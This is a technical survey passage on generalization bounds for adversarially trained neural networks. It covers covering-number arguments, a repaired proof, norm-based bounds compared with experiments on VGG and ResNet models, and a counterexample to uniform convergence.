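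A linear example shows that the step can fail. Let the training input be the origin of the plane, and let the adversary move it by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. The class contains the zero function and the 16 functions $x\mapsto c\cdot x$, where the vectors $c$ have length 1 and point in directions 11.25° apart, from 0° to 168.75°. The 16 nonzero functions form a uniform cover of the class at scale 0.1. Each of them covers itself. They also cover the zero function, because for any allowed input $x$, one of the 16 vectors $c$ is within 5.625° of perpendicular to $x$, so $|c\cdot x|\le\sin 5.625°\approx0.098$.

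The worst score of the zero function is 0, but the worst score of each of the 16 functions is −1, so no member of the cover is within 0.1 of the zero function after the adversary chooses the input. For the member with vector $c$, the shared input is $-c$, where its score and the zero function's score differ by 1. Another member is nearly zero at $-c$, but its own worst input is different.

This example shows that the inference from the definition fails, but it does not refute the theorem. The argument needs a cover in which a single member is close to $f$ at every allowed input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) makes the same distinction. A cover in the uniform norm, which measures the largest difference between two functions at any input, also covers the worst-case losses, but a cover that controls only an average difference over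 inputs need not.

### One member for every input

The set of averages constructed above already has the stronger property. The following argument is not in the paper, but it needs only the same lemma. Measure the error of $\hat W$ in the Frobenius norm, without multiplying by any input. The expected squared length of a single random matrix is at most $a^2$, so averaging $k$ of them gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat W-W\|_F^2\le\frac{a^2}k.$$

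Some outcome therefore has a Frobenius error of at most $a/\sqrt k$. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so for this one outcome

$$\|\hat Wx-Wx\|_2\le\frac a{\sqrt k}\,\|x\|_2\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

In the example with the row $(3,-1)$, 100 draws give a root-mean-square error of about 0.24, below the guaranteed bound of 0.4. Since $\hat W$ no longer depends on the input, it remains valid whatever input the adversary chooses. This stronger guarantee requires the same number of draws as before.

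The whole network then follows in four steps.

1. Cover layer $i$ to within $\eta_i$ in spectral norm. The averages may slightly exceed the norm limits, so replace each useful average by a matrix from the class that lies near it. This at most doubles the error, which four times as many draws can offset. The logarithm of the number of matrices is then at most $8a_i^2\ln(3h^2)/\eta_i^2$, with rounding included.

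2. Compare $f$ with the network $f'$ built from the chosen matrices, at any input of length at most $\tilde B$. Replacing one layer at a time, as in the weight-space cover, changes the vector of scores by at most

$$\tilde BP\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\eta_i}{s_i},\qquad P=\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i.$$

3. Divide the total error $\zeta$ among the layers in proportion to $(a_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, which makes the cover smallest. Adding the logarithms for all layers gives

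$$\ln\mathcal N\le\frac{8\tilde B^2P^2\ln(3h^2)}{\zeta^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

4. Apply the lemma on intermediate examples. The networks $f$ and $f'$ are close at every allowed input, including the shared one, so the circularity disappears. A change of $\zeta$ in the scores changes the ramp loss by at most $\sqrt2\,\zeta/\gamma$. Over $n$ examples, the vector of differences has length at most $\sqrt{2n}\,\zeta/\gamma$, and Dudley's integral gives

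$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})\le\frac{48\,\tilde BP\sqrt{\ln(3h^2)}\,\ln n}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\frac4n.$$

The robust generalization gap is at most twice this quantity plus the small confidence term. This bound matches the theorem in *Bridging the Gap* up to constants and the logarithms hidden in $\tilde O$, so the theorem is correct as stated, even though the printed proof does not establish it.

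The covering theorem for whole networks printed in *Bridging the Gap* also needs a correction, because its exponents do not lead to the paper's final bound and a factor $n$ is missing. Dudley's integral takes the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, so this logarithm must contain the square of $\tilde BP$ and the cube of the sum over layers to produce the final bound. It must also contain a factor $n$ when distance means the Euclidean length of the vector of differences on the sample. Without that factor, the generalization gap would appear to shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Bartlett and colleagues have the same squares and cube, and the squared norm of their whole data matrix includes the factor $n$. The errors in *Bridging the Gap* look like slips in writing out the formula, since the derivation above supplies the right powers.

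### What another logarithm can buy

The Frobenius norm is a crude way to control the spectral norm of a random error, because it adds up the errors in all directions. The matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard bound on the spectral norm of a sum of independent random matrices, works with the largest direction only. Let $r$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row or column of $W$. If $\hat W$ averages $k$ draws as before, the inequality gives

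$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat W-W\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2ar\ln(2h)}k}+\frac{2a\ln(2h)}{3k}.$$

For any $\eta\le r$, taking $k$ at least $4ar\ln(2h)/\eta^2$ makes the right side smaller than $\eta$. For larger $\eta$, the zero matrix is enough, since $\|W\|\le r$. This argument replaces the $a^2$ in the Frobenius argument with $4ar\ln(2h)$.

The extra logarithm is worthwhile when the weight is spread out, but not when one row or column contains all of it, because then $r=a$. In a $500\times500$ matrix with entries of equal size, $r=a/500$, and the number of draws falls by a factor of about 18. The steps for the whole network remain the same, so each $a_i$ in the theorem can be replaced by $\sqrt{a_ir_i}$, where $r_i$ bounds the row and column sums of layer $i$. This replacement introduces a constant and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(2h)}$.

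This version also recovers the (2,1) norm when all entries are equal, since $\sqrt{ar}$ then equals the sum of the row lengths. For other matrices, either quantity can be the smaller one. If a matrix has a single nonzero row of equal entries, $\sqrt{ar}$ is $\sqrt h$ times the (2,1) norm, while for the identity matrix $\sqrt{ar}=\sqrt h$ and the (2,1) norm is $h$.

### How much width the norms conceal

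*Bridging the Gap* describes its bound as matching the best-known ordinary bound, by Bartlett and colleagues. It matches only the version in their original preprint, which used entrywise $\ell_1$ norms. Their final version replaced these with (2,1) norms, which are never larger and can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

The difference is large for matrices with few zeros. In the introduction's example of five layers of width 500, the clean bound was about 3.5 before constants and logarithms, and the weight-space cover gave about 6.3. The 2024 bound is also 3.5 if every row has one nonzero weight, but about 79 if all entries of a layer have equal size. For entries of equal size, the version based on matrix Bernstein gives about 9, including its extra $\sqrt{\ln(2h)}$.

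So a bound without an explicit width factor can be larger than one with it. In an $h\times h$ layer whose entries all have the same absolute value, the entrywise norm is $h$ times the Frobenius norm, so $a_i$ reintroduces the width factor. The theorem is an improvement for wide layers with sparse weights, or if training keeps the entrywise norms small as the width grows.

Bartlett and colleagues used the entrywise norm in all their published figures and found that variants of the experiments with the (2,1) or the Frobenius norm in the correction factor gave nearly the same results. But those plots compare the distributions of normalized margins across data sets and stages of training, with axes rescaled for readability. A factor that is roughly the same for every network hardly affects such comparisons, although it changes the value of the bound.

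That value remains far above 1. In the example, constants and logarithms multiply the complexity by about 1,900, so even the most favourable case gives about 6,800, and the bound on the gap is twice that. *Bridging the Gap* concludes that standard and robust generalization have "nearly identical" complexity. This is true of upper bounds with the same weights and margin, since removing the attack only changes $\tilde B$ to $B$. As with the PAC-Bayes theorem, however, the actual gaps can still differ greatly.

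### The record since 2024

The COLT proceedings contain only a two-page extended abstract, which includes the theorem without a proof and refers readers to the full version. The preprint's public record lists a submission on 8 June 2024 and no later revision or correction.

The journal version of the weight-space cover paper, revised in May 2026 and published in June, does not mention the result or cite *Bridging the Gap*, although Xiao and Sun wrote both papers and the journal version cites other work from 2024 and 2025. The omission is not explained, and it alone is not evidence against the theorem. Xiao and colleagues still report a gap in width and depth between their upper and lower bounds, and they attribute the difference from the ordinary bound to the need for a separate induction method in the adversarial setting.

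The 2024 theorem would not have closed their gap. Their class limits only the Frobenius norm of each layer, by $M_i$, so a layer's entrywise norm can reach $hM_i$. For this class, the theorem gives a factor of $L^{3/2}h$ up to logarithms, compared with $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ from the weight-space cover. Closing the gap would require a better upper bound for the same class, or a lower bound that uses many units per layer.

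A different way to weaken the dependence on norms appears in a special architecture. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studied networks that reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements. Each layer carries out one step of an iterative algorithm, and all $L$ layers share a weight matrix with $N$ rows. For an attack that takes a single gradient step of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, the bound scales roughly like

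$$\sqrt{NL\ln(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

Kouni contrasts this with earlier bounds that grow like $\varepsilon$ times a product of spectral norms. Much of the difference arises because Kouni assumes that the network's outputs are bounded and uses a covering argument that counts the parameters of the shared matrix, so the norms enter only through a logarithm. The weight-space cover also gives a logarithmic dependence on the norms if the loss is capped at 1. Kouni's analysis also needs a lower limit $\kappa$ on the gradient, as the attack-specific bound of Farnia and colleagues did. In the experiments, networks with larger $N$ withstood stronger attacks better, although the bound on their generalization error grows with $N$.

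### The bounds for deep networks compared

The table lists the explicit factors in each bound for an $\ell_2$ attack, except the norms themselves, the margin and the sample size. It assumes that all layers have the same ratios between norms, and it omits most logarithms. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ can replace $B+\varepsilon$ in every bound for the worst-case loss. The table excludes networks with one hidden layer, for which Xiao and colleagues note that the weight-space cover improves the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

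| Bound | Loss covered | Special assumptions | Norms | Width | Depth | Input dimension | Perturbation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformation (2018) | Surrogate | None | Row sums of absolute weights; Frobenius and dual norms in the first layer | None | $\sqrt L$ | None | Separate term proportional to $\varepsilon$ |
| PAC-Bayes for the fast gradient method (2018) | One fixed attack | Smooth activation; gradient at least $\kappa$ | Spectral, Frobenius | $\sqrt h$ | $L^{3/2}$ | Through $h$ | $(B+\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon PG/\kappa)$ |
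| Cover of the perturbations (2022) | Worst-case | None | Spectral, (2,1) | Logarithmic | $L^{3/2}$, or more if spectral norms exceed 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $B+\varepsilon$, and a logarithm of $\varepsilon$ |
| Weight-space cover (2022) | Worst-case | None | Frobenius or spectral | $h$ | $\sqrt L$ | Through $h$ | $B+\varepsilon$ |
| PAC-Bayes for robust margins (2023) | Worst-case | None | Spectral, Frobenius | $\sqrt h$ | $L^{3/2}$ | Through $h$ | $B+\varepsilon$ |
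| Uniform cover (2024), with the repaired proof | Worst-case | None | Spectral, entrywise $\ell_1$ | Logarithmic | $L^{3/2}$ | Logarithmic | $B+\varepsilon$ |
| Unfolding networks (2025) | One fixed attack | One shared matrix; bounded outputs; gradient at least $\kappa$ | Spectral, inside a logarithm | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt L$ | Not stated | $\sqrt{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}$ |

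## What the norms of trained networks explain (2022–2026)

Most bounds for deep networks can explain a robust generalization gap several times larger than the ordinary one only if adversarial training produces larger norms or smaller margins. In the journal paper on the weight-space cover, Xiao and colleagues found that it produces both, but their experiments don't establish that the norms cause the gap. Kim, Park and colleagues compared 1,344 networks in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023) and found almost no relation between the gap and the product of spectral norms.

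### The VGG experiments

VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 of them, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs and to 0.001 after 150. The adversary was PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, run for 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

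For each network they calculated the part of the bound that depends on training,

$$W=\frac1\gamma\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_F .$$

They set $\gamma$ to the 5th percentile of the training-set margins, measured on clean images after ordinary training and on PGD images after adversarial training.

$W$ was larger after adversarial training in all the architectures Xiao and colleagues compared, on both data sets. Most of the difference came from the norms. The margins were also smaller at the 1st, 3rd and 5th percentiles, but the researchers consider the margins' contribution modest. The pattern was the same, with larger numbers, when they replaced each Frobenius norm with the layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. They did not report the product of spectral norms for these networks.

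For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they measured the generalization gap in all four combinations of training method and test images:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

Adversarial training thus widened the gap even on clean images, and the attack widened it further.

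### Changing the norms with weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so it acts directly on the norms. Most of the 88 networks used a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the best value for robust accuracy. When they trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 adversarially without weight decay, they found larger norm products and larger robust gaps. This is better evidence of a causal link between the norms and the gap than the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training, because the training method stays the same.

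They then raised the weight decay from $10^{-3}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$. The norms fell steadily and the gap narrowed, but the training error rose. At $6\times10^{-3}$ and above, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, meaning the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. At $9\times10^{-3}$, the training and test errors were both 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

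The narrower gap at high weight decay is therefore partly a result of failed training. Xiao and colleagues report the smallest gaps at weight decays between $3\times10^{-3}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$, but the gap at $9\times10^{-3}$ must be about zero, since the two errors are equal. Smaller norms helped only while the network could still fit the attacked images. Even then, a smaller gap need not mean better robustness, because the best weight decay for robust accuracy was lower than any value in this range.

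The smallest "weight norm" reported for adversarial training in this range was $6.01\times10^{12}$, at a weight decay of $4\times10^{-3}$, compared with $1.90\times10^{12}$ for ordinary training. Both figures are probably values of $W$, the product divided by the margin, because the norms themselves kept falling beyond $4\times10^{-3}$. In either case, weight decay did not bring the figure for adversarial training down to that for ordinary training.

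Spread evenly over 19 layers, the remaining factor of 3.2 amounts to norms about 6% larger in each layer. Multiplying norms over many layers compounds such small differences, so the product is sensitive to differences between two networks but is a poor guide to how much their generalization gaps should differ.

### Splitting the gap into two factors

Xiao and colleagues explain the four gaps by a product $C\cdot W$, in which $C$ depends on the setting and $W$ on the trained network. For clean and attacked images they use

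$$C_{\mathrm{std}}=B\sqrt L,\qquad C_{\mathrm{adv}}=(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}.$$

They attribute the increase from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the larger $W$ after adversarial training, and the increase from 26.34 to 58.90 points to $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$. In their view, better training methods might reduce $W$, but $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is inherent in the adversarial problem.

This account assumes that the gaps are proportional to their upper bounds, which is not true of the ordinarily trained network under attack. If the two factors multiplied, its robust gap would be $10.45\cdot58.90/26.34\approx23$ points. The measured gap was zero because the network misclassified every attacked training and test image. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate. They are right that a network that has learned nothing about attacked images has nothing to generalize, and a gap of zero is consistent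 with any upper bound.

However, without this case the split depends on the order of the comparisons. Attacking the adversarially trained network raises the gap by 33 points, but attacking the ordinarily trained network lowers it by 10. The attack's effect depends on whether the network has fitted the attacked training images, so it can't be separated from the effect of training.

### The attack factor with matched bounds

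The two expressions for $C$ also come from different proofs. $C_{\mathrm{std}}$ is from a 2018 bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, who removed one layer at a time, and $C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is from the weight-space cover. Their ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{adv}}}{C_{\mathrm{std}}}=\Big(1+\frac\varepsilon B\Big)h\sqrt{\ln L}.$$

On CIFAR-10 the width $h$ is at least 3,072, the input dimension, so the predicted ratio exceeds 5,000 for 19 layers, while the measured gaps differ by a factor of 2.2. Nearly all of the predicted ratio comes from the width term, which does not depend on the attack, since it stays in the weight-space bound when $\varepsilon=0$. Three of the four researchers had argued in their 2023 PAC-Bayes paper that such mismatches between robust and ordinary bounds are purely mathematical.

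A fair comparison uses the same proof with and without the attack. In the weight-space and PAC-Bayes bounds, an $\ell_\infty$ attack then changes only the maximum $\ell_2$ norm of the inputs, from $B$ to at most $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This calculation is not in either paper.

As in the linear case, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 90% of a typical image's length on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. The attack therefore multiplies the bound by 1.90 on MNIST and by 1.06 on CIFAR-10.

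Even these factors are slightly too large, because $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ assumes that the perturbation points in the same direction as the image. The perturbation that lengthens an image most raises every pixel by $\varepsilon$, which gives a squared length of

$$\|x\|_2^2+2\varepsilon\sum_jx_j+\varepsilon^2d .$$

For images of typical length and average brightness (a mean pixel value of 0.13 on MNIST and 0.47 on CIFAR-10), this gives factors of 1.58 on MNIST and 1.05 on CIFAR-10. If each channel is first standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the original formula gives 1.97 on MNIST and about 1.13 on CIFAR-10. In every version, the attack lengthens MNIST images much more than CIFAR-10 images.

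The measured robust gaps are in the opposite order. In the 2023 paper, Xiao and colleagues report robust gaps for VGG-19 of 9.67 points on MNIST and 51.41 points on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues' networks showed the same order. This does not contradict the bounds, because the weights and margins also differ between the data sets. But the length of the attacked inputs can't be why robust generalization is so much harder on CIFAR-10.

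It also explains little of the difference between a single network's two gaps, as was the case for the wide ResNet of Schmidt and colleagues. The gaps of the adversarially trained VGG-19 would be proportional to matched bounds only if the network's margins on clean images were about 2.1 times its margins on attacked ones. That is possible, since an attack lowers margins, but Xiao and colleagues use the same $W$ for both gaps and do not report clean margins for adversarially trained networks. If margins do account for the difference, the attack's contribution depends on training, because training determines how far an attack can lower them.

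### Predicted and measured increases on three data sets

The 2023 paper also gives the values of matched PAC-Bayes bounds, calculated from the spectral complexity and margins of trained VGG-19 networks. They test the weight factor better than the two-factor formula, because the width term is the same in both bounds. The ratios in this table compare the robust gap or bound after adversarial training with the clean gap or bound after ordinary training:

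| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gap, ordinary training | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Ratio of the gaps | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Ratio of the bounds | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

The bounds correctly rank the three data sets by difficulty under both ordinary and adversarial training. They also increase under adversarial training in every case, which they must do for the theory to explain the larger gaps.

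The bound predicts the size of the gap's increase poorly. On MNIST the gap grew by a far larger factor than the bound, and on the other two data sets by a far smaller one. The two growth factors rank the data sets in opposite orders, partly because a gap cannot exceed 100 points. On CIFAR-100, for example, a clean gap of 23.61 points could grow at most 4.2-fold. Measured in points, however, the gap's increases of 8.5, 42.2 and 55.2 follow the order of the bounds.

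The bounds do less well in comparisons between data sets. The robust gap on MNIST was almost the same as the clean gap on CIFAR-10, but the bound for clean CIFAR-10 was about 41,000 times larger. The robust gap on CIFAR-10 was more than twice the clean gap on CIFAR-100, but its bound was nearly six times smaller. So the bounds can rank networks correctly within clean or robust training and still rank them wrongly between the two, which is the comparison that matters here.

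On CIFAR-10, larger input norms explain only a small part of the 45-fold increase in the bound, so most of the increase must come from the weights and margins. If all of it came from the weights, an increase of about 22% in the norm of each of 19 layers would be enough.

### When larger weights leave the network unchanged

A complexity measure should stay the same when the weights change but the network's function does not. In a plain ReLU network, $W$ meets this requirement for the simple layer rescalings discussed earlier.

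Batch normalization removes this property. For each unit, it subtracts the average input over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles each unit's input and its standard deviation, so the outputs and margins stay the same, but the layer's norm doubles. If batch normalization follows all 16 convolutional layers of a VGG-19, doubling their weights multiplies $W$ by $2^{16}=65{,}536$ without changing any prediction.

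Xiao and colleagues do not say whether their networks use batch normalization, although VGG implementations for CIFAR-10 often do. If so, adversarial training could produce larger norms for a reason unrelated to generalization. The loss does not depend on the length of a normalized layer's weight vector $w$, so its gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and every gradient step makes $w$ slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the two effects balance when

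$$\|w\|^4=\frac{\eta\,g^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $g$ is the typical length of the gradient when $\|w\|=1$. This holds for plain stochastic gradient descent after long training at a constant learning rate. Doubling $g$ would lengthen $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and over 16 layers the product would grow 256-fold. Adversarial training changes the gradients, so an increase in the product of this size would not require a more complex function.

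The same formula complicates the weight-decay experiments. Raising $\lambda$ eightfold, from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-3}$, would shorten each weight vector by a factor of about 1.7 and reduce the product over 16 layers by a factor of 4,096. Shorter weight vectors also turn further with each gradient step, so a smaller gap could result from the change in training rather than from the smaller norms. Folding each normalization into the neighbouring weights before calculating the norms would remove the ambiguity about the function, but not the effect on training.

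*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, makes this point more generally. Small changes in network size, optimizer or stopping rule usually have little effect on how well a network generalizes, but many proposed measures change much more. The paper recommends auditing measures for this fragility and designing them to respect the network's invariances.

### More training images

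For fixed $W$, the bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG networks on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-100, so one can compare this rate with the measured gaps. If each network fitted its training set completely, the gap is 100% minus the test accuracy:

| | 10,000 images | 30,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary training, clean gap | 74 | 46 | 37 |
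| VGG-16, adversarial training, robust gap | 88 | 83 | 81 |
| VGG-19, ordinary training, clean gap | 68 | 47 | 38 |
| VGG-19, adversarial training, robust gap | 88 | 83 | 79 |

Training on five times as many images should reduce the bound by a factor of 2.2 if $W$ stays fixed. For VGG-16, the clean gap fell by a factor of 2.0, but the robust gap fell by a factor of less than 1.1. For the bound to shrink only as much as the robust gap, $W$ would have to roughly double as the training set grows. Xiao and colleagues caution against inferring trends in the norms from these experiments, because 50,000 images were too few for acceptable accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their adversarially trained networks classified at most 21% of the attacked test images correctly.

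### Rankings from 1,344 networks

Comparing two kinds of training can't separate the norms from the other differences between them. Kim and colleagues therefore trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings. They used three architectures (a ResNet-18 and two wide ResNets) and four training methods: ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples. The other six settings were the number of attack steps, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The robust gap, measured with ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, ranged from 0 to 70 points.

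They then ranked the networks by their gap and by each of a set of measures calculated on the training data, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and values near 0 mean the measure is no better than chance. Without ties, $\tau=0.37$ means the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs.

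| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar loss on attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Average margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Average loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |
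| Size of the input gradient, clean images | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. The margins in this table are differences between predicted probabilities, not between scores.

Across all networks, ranking by the product of spectral norms did slightly worse than chance, and fixing the architecture only removed the negative correlation. The product of Frobenius norms did better once the architecture was fixed. Norms differ greatly between architectures for reasons unrelated to generalization. The logarithm of the product (with each norm squared) was between about 50 and 100 for ResNet-18, but between 140 and 200 for one of the wide ResNets.

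Kim and colleagues also calculated how the measures behave when only one setting changes. When only the training method changed, as in the VGG experiments, the average $\tau$ was 0.48 for the Frobenius product and 0.15 for the spectral product. The standard deviations were about 0.4 for both, so the relation varied greatly with the other settings. No measure was reliable in every setting. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reached the same conclusion for ordinary training after comparing 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and also showed that averages over many settings can hide the cases in which a measure fails.

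The ordinarily trained networks in the sample also complicate the analysis, because they can have a robust gap near zero simply by failing on attacked training images. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis using only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on these images. With the architecture fixed, the Frobenius product reached 0.47 and the path norm 0.64. The spectral product rose to 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across architectures. Larger weights therefore tend to accompany larger gaps among networks that have learned to resist the attack, but the evidence is much stronger for Frobenius norms than for spectral norms.

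Much of this relation may reflect how closely the networks fit their training data. The last column of the table compares only networks with a similar loss on attacked training images, and there the correlation for the Frobenius product falls to 0.11. That column also mixes architectures, which weakens the correlation too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fit.

A regression gives a similar result. For the networks with a loss of at most 1.5, the loss together with either norm product explained 88% of the variation in the gap. The loss together with the least useful measures explained 86%, so the loss alone can explain no more than that. The norms add at most a few percentage points to what the training loss explains, although a linear regression across architectures may miss part of their effect.

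None of these results tests the complete formula. The bounds depend on the product of norms divided by the margin, but Kim and colleagues ranked the norms and margins separately. ResNets also usually contain batch normalization, so their raw norms are ambiguous in the same way as in the VGG experiments. The spectral product alone could therefore correlate weakly even if a properly normalized version correlated better.

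### Larger margins and larger gaps

For fixed norms, a larger margin makes every bound smaller. But Kim and colleagues found that networks with larger average margins on attacked training images had larger robust gaps, the strongest relation in their study. They concluded that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization.

A simpler explanation is that the gap depends heavily on how well a network fits its training set. The networks that classified all attacked training images correctly did so for at most 65% of attacked test images, so their gaps were at least 35 points. A network that fit its training set less closely could have a smaller gap without being more robust. When Kim and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss, the correlation between margin and gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13.

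Larger margins also went with higher robust accuracy on test images, with $\tau=0.60$ across all networks. A measure can therefore predict both a larger gap and better test performance. The correlation does not show that larger margins always help, because it includes the ordinarily trained networks, which have small margins under attack and almost no robustness. The highest robust test accuracies occurred at an intermediate training loss, between 0.5 and 1.0.

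The margins in the bounds also differ from these. They are differences between scores, which can grow with the weights, rather than between probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1. Kim and colleagues used an average margin, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a low percentile, which depends on the training examples with the smallest margins. Kim and colleagues also tested $1/\gamma^2$, with $\gamma$ at the 10th percentile of the probability margins. Its correlation with the gap was 0.35 for attacked images, in the direction the bounds suggest, but it vanished for networks with a loss of at most 1.5. Squaring also removes the sign of the margin, so this measure can't distinguish a network that classifies an attacked image correctly by a wide margin from one that misclassifies it by the same margin.

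Kim and colleagues checked their findings on more than 100 published models from RobustBench, including transformers and networks trained on synthetic images. For models with the same architecture, the product of Frobenius norms had an average $\tau$ of 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.30. The margin measures again tracked the gap more consistently. A stronger attack would probably not change these rankings much, because when Kim and colleagues also measured the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the CIFAR-10 models, it was almost a linear function of the gap under PGD, with two exceptions.

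## What norm bounds leave out: training time, sample size and the need for large weights

A bound on an error rate guarantees something only if it is below 1. When Xiao and colleagues calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for trained VGG-19 networks in 2023, every value was above 10,000. The last column below shows how many training images would bring the robust bound down to 1 if the norms and margins stayed the same.

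| | Bound, ordinary training | Bound, adversarial training | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $1.33\times10^4$ | $3.23\times10^4$ | $6\times10^{13}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | $1.34\times10^9$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{26}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ | $1\times10^{31}$ |

The numbers are so large because the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Dividing it by $6\times10^{10}$ requires $3.6\times10^{21}$ times as many images. The 300 million synthetic images used to train the leading CIFAR-10 model would reduce it by a factor of only about 77.

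Depth explains much of the excess, because the overestimates in each layer multiply. Spread over 19 layers, $6\times10^{10}$ is a factor of about 3.7 per layer. The product of spectral norms assumes that every layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most, and that ReLU removes none of it.

In their journal paper on the weight-space cover, Xiao and colleagues call this the main limitation of norm-based bounds in both ordinary and robust learning. They argue that the bounds are still useful for studying how the generalization gap depends on norms and margins. But bounds above 1 can't by themselves establish that dependence, and the evidence from trained networks is mixed.

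### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the bounds for ordinary learning at least correctly reflect the effect of more data. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST digits, using one image per training step. They stopped training when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10.

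The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, using 16 times as many images would divide the error by 3.3 and multiply the bounds by at least 6.6. A bound that counts parameters doesn't grow with $n$, because the number of weights stays the same.

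The bounds improved when each training step used more images, so the growth is not universal. But Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a deeper problem in uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for every network in a class at once. They constructed an example in which the bound stays loose even when the class contains only the networks that training finds.

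### A classifier that generalizes but has no useful uniform bound

In the example, each input has a few coordinates that contain the signal $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The other $D$ coordinates contain Gaussian noise with an average squared length of 32. Training starts with zero weights and adds $y_ix_i$ for each training example, so the weights contain the signal and the noise of the whole training set.

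If $D=1{,}000n$, the margin $y(w\cdot x)$ takes roughly these values, give or take about 1 for a new example:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is right on all training examples and almost all new ones, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of the training set with the noise reversed. This copy is as likely as the original, since Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in either direction.

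A uniform bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ may fail on a share $\delta$ of the possible training sets, but these sets must be the same for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all training sets, the bound holds on both the set and its reversed copy. The classifier trained on one of these sets has a test error near 0 but misclassifies every point in the reversed copy. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 1 even though every classifier in the class generalizes almost perfectly.

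Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

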